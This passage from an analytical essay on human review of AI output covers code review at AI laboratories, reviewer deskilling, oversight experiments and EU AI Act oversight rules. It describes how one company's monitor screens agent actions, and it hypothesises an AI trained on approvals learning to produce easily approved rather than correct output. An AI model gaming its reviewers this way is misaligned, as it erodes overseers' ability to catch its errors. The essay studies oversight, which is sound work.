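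The revert rate also misses unnoticed defects, defects that developers fix without undoing the original change, and code that will be hard to maintain. It can look low while output grows quickly, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. He et al. also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written changes. In the one or two weeks after such a change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

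He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower or hidden harms. To find out whether review had weakened, the company would need to know how many faulty changes reached its reviewers and how many they stopped. A bank has the same problem if it judges its reviewers only by the share of loans that default. A better AI or a stronger economy can keep that share steady while the reviewers catch fewer bad loans.

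### Review inside AI laboratories

The companies that build AI are among its heaviest users. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before it launched its coding tool in February 2025.

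Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity and not quality, but reviewers still have to check all the extra code. Anthropic warns that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as quickly as its AI, Claude, can write it.

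An automated Claude reviewer now examines proposed code changes before Anthropic merges them. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. That would have been a real improvement, since those bugs had got past the safeguards in use at the time. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes its engineers missed in code that engineers had written, so the test is weaker evidence of how well Claude catches its own mistakes, which it may be inclined to repeat when reviewing its own code.

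In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its AI agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most urgent to people.

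Human reviewers saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. These checks look for dangerous behaviour by agents and are separate from ordinary code review, so they don't measure how much code people read. Reviewing fifty cases a week may be enough if the automated systems choose them well. To judge that, Anthropic would need to know how many serious problems were in the transcripts no person saw.

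Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. It treats this as evidence that Claude's work has improved, which may be right, but staff would also correct Claude less if they had stopped looking closely. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such figures don't show whether people understand the code or only react when something fails. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Selsam describes only his own habits, and he may be reviewing the work in other ways, such as by testing the code.

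Staff may reasonably spend less time reviewing routine code if AI writes it well and automated tests catch most of the remaining errors, so high volume doesn't prove that review at these companies has failed.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who rarely works without AI may also become less able to judge its output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI gradually weakens the abilities needed to oversee it well. They build on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, even though they must still take over when it fails.

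At the bank, a loss of skill would be especially harmful if officers had to decide the files that the gatekeeper blocks. Suppose relying on AI reduces each officer's accuracy from 70% to 60%. A majority of five independent officers would then be right 68.3% of the time instead of 83.7%. With the strong AI and the careful gatekeeper, the bank's overall accuracy would fall from 91.1% to 88.4%. The bank might not notice the officers' loss of skill while the AI handled most files well.

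The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper, so it argues from other people's research and reports no new experiment. The evidence it cites varies in strength:

- An observational study at several medical centres raised concerns that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies became less skilled without it. It examined professionals at work, but other changes over the same period could have affected their performance.
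- A study that measured people's brain activity while they wrote essays found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. People may simply have been thinking less hard during the task, so this does not show that they lost a skill.
- Developers have described feeling detached from code they had to review and struggling to stay attentive. These accounts suggest what may go wrong, but not how common it is or how many errors people miss as a result.
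- Older research on automation found that people who passively monitor a system lose track of what it is doing. This is relevant to reviewers, but the systems were very different from today's AI.

Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe, provide stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who learned without it. Code reviewers need these skills. The experiments show that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but they don't show that experienced reviewers lose one they already have. A bank may therefore have more reason to worry about its new officers than about those who spent years reading files without AI.

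Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an AI on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the AI may learn to produce output that is easy to approve rather than correct. The next reviewer would then find its mistakes harder to spot. This risk is plausible for systems that learn from approvals, but the paper does not report it as an observed result.

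One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine leaves the user to judge the results, while an AI agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. Another is that AI is changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. The first reply explains why oversight is demanding, but neither is evidence of how much skill reviewers lose. To measure that, researchers would have to test regularly, over months or years, how many errors reviewers can find without AI, and compare them with similar reviewers who use it less.

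## When gatekeeping works

A reviewer who has kept his skills can still let the AI's mistakes through. A 2026 commentary on medical AI, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, argues that effective oversight needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene, but does not test these conditions. Researchers have tested some related conditions, but mostly one at a time, and almost never in a working organisation.

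### Judging the case before seeing the AI

A person who sees the AI's answer first may read the file looking for whatever supports it. If she writes down her own conclusion before seeing the AI's, she can compare the two. But she may then defend her conclusion even when the AI is right.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and analysed the answers of 218. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

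One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answers. Another saw the advice first, and a third had no AI. Both groups with AI received six correct and six misleading recommendations.

| Outcome | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Exactly the answer the misleading advice proposed | 25.8% | 46.8% |
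| Correct answer after correct advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Yan compared both groups with the group that had no AI by dividing each group's odds of a correct answer by the odds in the group without AI. An odds ratio below 1 means that a group answered correctly less often than the group without AI. The ratio was 0.577 (95% confidence interval 0.436 to 0.764) for people who saw misleading advice first. It was 1.125 (0.864 to 1.466) for those who judged first, so there was no clear evidence that the misleading advice reduced their accuracy. This comparison is a little uneven because Yan prompted the group without AI, but not the group that judged first, to reread the scenario before giving a final answer.

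The evidence is less clear on whether judging first does harm when the advice is correct. The raw difference was only one percentage point, and on the raw figures judging first is better overall if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Yan's adjusted estimates show a larger loss with correct advice, which raises that threshold to about 22%, with a confidence interval that extends above 40%. The bank's strong AI is wrong 15% of the time, so the experiment can't settle which order would be better there. Judging first would probably help with the weak AI, which is wrong 40% of the time.

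These were multiple-choice answers to written scenarios, and the "correct" answer was the one the panel thought best. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that changing the order alone can protect people from bad advice.

### A trial in which judging first did not help

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, obtained a different result. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen of the participants were students, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

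The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it steadily worse without telling them. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their classification. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

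Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The trial provides no evidence that judging first helps.

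As the AI got worse, the final answers of people who judged first became less accurate, although their initial answers did not. They had recorded correct judgements and then abandoned them.

### What may separate the two trials

One possible explanation is that the trainee teachers could recognise the AI's error and the physicians could not. The scenario contained plainly worded evidence against the misleading teaching advice. A heart murmur is harder to check, and nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Most people did not report a problem even though, in the last block, the AI was always wrong and the picture of each heartbeat came from a different recording from the sound.

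However, the participants' first answers show that they could often hear whether a recording was normal. Many had the evidence to contradict the AI on a particular patient, even if they did not realise that the system was failing. They may have deferred to the AI because of its stated accuracy. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree, the odds favour the AI by (0.96/0.04) / (0.80/0.20) = 6 to 1, so changing the answer would be sensible if the figure were true. Yan's procedure included no such claim about the AI's accuracy.

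Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may therefore keep that answer from influencing how people read the case, but still leave them with a false belief about how good the AI is. Similarly, in Schlicker and colleagues' study, participants' confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

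The tasks also differed in what people had to record. The trainee teachers had to choose a reason as well as an answer, which may have made them look at the evidence again. The physicians chose only "normal" or "abnormal" and stated their confidence. No experiment has varied these features separately, so the explanations are guesses. A bank that wants its reviewer to judge first should probably ask for a written reason too, and should not give the reviewer an accuracy figure that may be out of date.

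### Information the AI does not have

A reviewer adds most when he is right on the files that the AI gets wrong, and his average accuracy does not show whether he is. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time. When one of them disagrees with the strong AI on a file, he sends it to a sealed ballot of officers who have not seen the AI's recommendation.

| Reviewer's accuracy on files the AI gets wrong | Reviewer's accuracy on files the AI gets right | Bank right overall |
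|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 89.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 92.3% |
| 95% | 77% | 93.8% |

The reviewer in the first row has much the same blind spots as the AI, perhaps because he works from the same accounts. The reviewer in the last row might call the firm's customers to confirm its invoices. He disagrees with more of the AI's correct recommendations, but the officers can correct most of these mistakes.

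The theory behind this condition is strong, and Lu and colleagues' simulations of separate AI signals are consistent with it. But neither of the two trials gave extra information to some reviewers but not others. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had only a recording and a few facts about each patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient and check vital signs. Better information also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will fully correct an error. The Greek teachers had a list of which answers were correct but still left much of the error in a colleague's or an AI's mark.

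### Warnings about AI errors

A warning is the easiest safeguard to put in place. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. People with no medical role classified images of cells as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether the images had more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of dark and light cells. The task was easy enough for people to do well without the AI.

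The table shows how often people misclassified those ten images while the AI was advising them.

| Experiment and message | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

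In the first experiment, the message about errors reduced mistakes compared with no message, though the difference became clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The message about correct recommendations had no clear effect. The effects of the two messages did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives only limited support for stating an error rate instead of an accuracy rate.

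The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, but the small difference seen while the AI was on could easily have been due to chance. A group working without AI made mistakes on only 4% of the same images, so even people who had read the warning did far worse than they would have done without AI.

The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had been warned misclassified 15% of such images, while AI users who had not been warned misclassified 24% and people who had never had AI advice misclassified 6%. Only the AI users who had not been warned did significantly worse than the people who had never had advice. But the two groups of AI users did not differ significantly, so the evidence of a benefit is weaker than these error rates suggest.

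Ignorance of the AI's error rate does not seem to have been the main problem. In the first experiment, people who received no message estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they had followed more of its wrong advice than those who received a warning. A more useful warning might describe where the AI fails. A reviewer told that it often misses double-counted invoices would know to look for them. Vicente and Matute did not test warnings of this kind. The warnings they did test caused no visible loss of accuracy on images where the AI was right, but almost nobody would have got those wrong anyway.

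### Accountability

A reviewer who must answer for a bad decision has more reason to check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier simulator study of professional pilots, found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The small accuracy bonus in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues made no difference either.

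Accountability can also push people towards the AI. Vicente and Matute note that people may follow its advice against their own judgement because they fear being blamed for wrongly contradicting it. Suppose the bank criticises its reviewer three times as severely for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly agreeing with it. To minimise expected criticism, he should object only when he is more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong. If both mistakes drew equal criticism, the threshold would be 50%.

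A bank that wants accountability to encourage checking therefore has to blame reviewers for both mistakes in proportion to the harm each does. It also has to judge reviewers on whether they examined the file properly, because even careful reviewers will sometimes be wrong. Neither simulator study tested uneven blame, so this advice rests on the arithmetic rather than an experiment.

Some failures are also beyond one reviewer's control. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and AI developers should share responsibility, because they can monitor results across many patients and may notice a malfunction that a busy doctor would miss.

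### A second reviewer

Two careful gatekeepers should catch more errors than one. If each independently catches 60% of the strong AI's wrong recommendations and either can block a recommendation, together they catch 84%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 24 wrong ones get through instead of 60, but the pair also blocks 162 correct ones instead of 85. If the officers then decide the blocked files by sealed ballot, the bank is right 92.9% of the time with two careful gatekeepers and 91.1% with one.

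Most of that benefit disappears if the second gatekeeper sees the first one's signature and checks less carefully. If he does no better than the hasty gatekeeper, who catches 10%, the bank still pays for two reviews, but the pair catches only 64% of wrong recommendations and 54 get through.

Experiments on aircrews suggest that this danger is real. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared students who monitored a simulated flight alone or in pairs. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced how often students followed contradicted instructions, but not how often they missed events.

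*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) repeated the comparison with professional pilots. Crews of two again showed no advantage over pilots flying alone. Neither training nor prompts to verify the automation had a measurable effect. Some pilots who responded to a false engine fire warning later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Asking reviewers why they agreed with a recommendation may therefore not reveal what they checked.

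These studies are more than twenty years old and involved simpler automation. They tested pairs of people who shared a task and could each assume that the other was watching. The calculation for two careful gatekeepers assumes that reviewers reach their conclusions without seeing each other's, which the studies did not test. They give a bank good reason to distrust a second signature on the same form, but little evidence about a separate second review.

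### Authority to disagree

More senior people may overrule a reviewer who finds a mistake. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied dissent under unequal power with 96 people in South Korea, divided into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. In a text chat, each group chose a candidate for promotion in one task and a contractor in another. The instructions led seniors to favour a safe option and juniors a bolder one.

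Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI regularly posted questions and gentle arguments against the majority's view. In the other half, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI raises its own objections | AI also relays the junior's |
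|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without being punished for it. Juniors were more satisfied when the AI raised its own objections, but they felt no safer. Having the AI relay the juniors' messages anonymously made matters worse. Some juniors watched the seniors dismiss their arguments, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

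In the experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues report that the AI's objections left decisions largely unchanged. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether more dissent would have improved the decisions. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI, and the hierarchy lasted less than two hours. The ratings are therefore better evidence about how dissent feels than about how to prevent mistakes.

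The result still shows why being allowed to object differs from having the authority to stop a decision. Suppose the careful gatekeeper can only advise, and senior colleagues accept one in five of his objections, whether right or wrong. His effective catch rate falls from 60% to 12%, and his false-rejection rate from 10% to 2%. Although he reads every file thoroughly, he has almost the same effect on the bank as the hasty gatekeeper, who catches 10% and wrongly rejects 2%.

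A safer rule for the bank would be to hold a loan when a gatekeeper objects, until someone replies in writing. The gatekeeper should also object under his own name, before the officers vote if possible. Lee and colleagues did not test such a rule, but the experience of the juniors in their study suggests that sending an objection through an AI may make it easier to ignore.

### How to measure a gatekeeper

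A bank can test its reviewer to find out which of these conditions he needs. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) proposes putting known errors among the cases, measuring how often reviewers catch them, and setting thresholds at which the AI must defer. The trial is a small example of this method, because the researchers knew which of the AI's answers were wrong.

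The bank could test its reviewer with old applications from firms that later defaulted, each paired with a recommendation to approve. These test cases should look like ordinary work and include errors of judgement as well as typing errors. Someone must remove them before any payment goes out. If the bank plants too many, the reviewer may start to expect mistakes and check more carefully than usual.

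With 20 planted errors, the bank can distinguish a careful gatekeeper, who should catch about 12, from a hasty one, who should catch about two. Smaller differences take much longer to detect because they require more planted errors. The bank would need nearly 200 to have an 80% chance of noticing that a catch rate has fallen from 60% to 50%.

The bank must also measure false rejections. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, notes that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. To measure this, the bank needs applications from firms that repaid, paired with correct recommendations. It should use more of these than planted errors, because correct recommendations are more common in real files. With 100 of each, the margin of error on the careful gatekeeper's catch rate is about 10 percentage points, or 14 of the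 strong AI's 150 wrong recommendations in 1,000 files. The margin on his false-rejection rate is smaller, about 6 points, but that is 50 of the 850 correct recommendations.

If the bank reverses whatever the gatekeeper rejects, his catch rate must be almost six times his false-rejection rate to improve on the strong AI's accuracy. Only the careful gatekeeper meets that standard, and he barely does.

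Schlicker and colleagues define success in two ways. People working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the heart-sound trial, participants did worse than the AI in the first block and worse than their own unaided judgement in the other three. A bank should check both measures. With the weak AI and the careful gatekeeper, officers who follow every approved recommendation do better than the AI alone but worse than officers working without it.

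If the reviewer records his judgement before he sees the recommendation, the bank can count how often the AI led him to correct a mistake and how often it led him to abandon a correct answer. Planted errors can't provide both counts. Yan could count these changes only for the trainees who judged before seeing the advice. When the advice was misleading, they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 10.3% of all cases. When it was correct, they changed an incorrect answer to a correct one in 19.5% of all cases. Both percentages include answers that could not have changed in that direction, so they understate how readily people switched.

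The same records can reveal that an AI is failing even if no individual reviewer notices. Suppose a physician working alone is right 75% of the time and his errors are independent of the AI's. He will disagree with the AI on 30% of recordings when it is 90% accurate, and on 75% when it is always wrong. At the bank, if the strong AI's accuracy fell to 60%, an officer's first reading would differ from its recommendation on 46% of files, up from 36%. The change would be clear after about 400 files. Recording a first judgement can therefore be worthwhile even if, as in the heart-sound trial, it does not improve the reviewer's final answer.

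### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the rule, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

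- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

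The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

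These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses covered by the first date. The Act's credit category covers individuals' creditworthiness, so the committee's loans to firms might fall outside it.

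Experiments support these requirements unevenly. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. Warnings helped in only two of Vicente and Matute's three experiments while the AI was on, and training made no measurable difference to professional aircrews. Gatekeepers must be able to override an AI, but the physicians in the heart-sound trial could do so on every recording and often didn't when they should have. Article 26 comes closer to what a gatekeeper needs because it requires authority and support as well as competence.

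The most important word in the rule on biometric matches is "separately", because two people who look at the same match together could repeat the aircrews' failure. The operator can be one of the two, but the second person would have to examine the images before learning what the operator concluded.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require them to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. An organisation could therefore give its reviewers training, a warning and a stop button without knowing whether they catch any errors. Testing them with planted errors would give it evidence of whether they can oversee the system "effectively", as the Article requires.

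### The conditions and their evidence

The table includes two conditions that earlier sections examined: enough time, and objecting before colleagues vote.

| Condition | Best evidence | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI | Randomised experiments by Yan and by Schlicker and colleagues | Protected trainee teachers from misleading advice, but did not help physicians | Mixed; may depend on whether people can see the error and what they believe about the AI |
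| Information the AI lacks | Mathematical models and simulations | Large benefit if the reviewer is right where the AI is wrong | Strong in theory, with little direct testing |
| Warnings about AI errors | Three experiments by Vicente and Matute | Fewer mistakes in two experiments, no clear effect in the third while the AI was on | Mixed, from an easy artificial task |
| Accountability | Flight simulations with students and pilots | Helped students, but no significant effect on pilots | Mixed and old |
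| A second reviewer | Flight simulations with students and pilots | Pairs made as many automation errors as individuals | Consistent for shared monitoring, but separate review remains untested |
| Authority to disagree | Group experiment by Lee and colleagues | AI objections raised juniors' satisfaction but left decisions largely unchanged | Weak on accuracy, because the tasks had no correct answer |
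| Enough time | Records from one software company | Human review became less common as output grew | From a working organisation, but observational |
| Objecting before colleagues vote | Calculations for the credit committee | An early objection can change more votes | Theory only |
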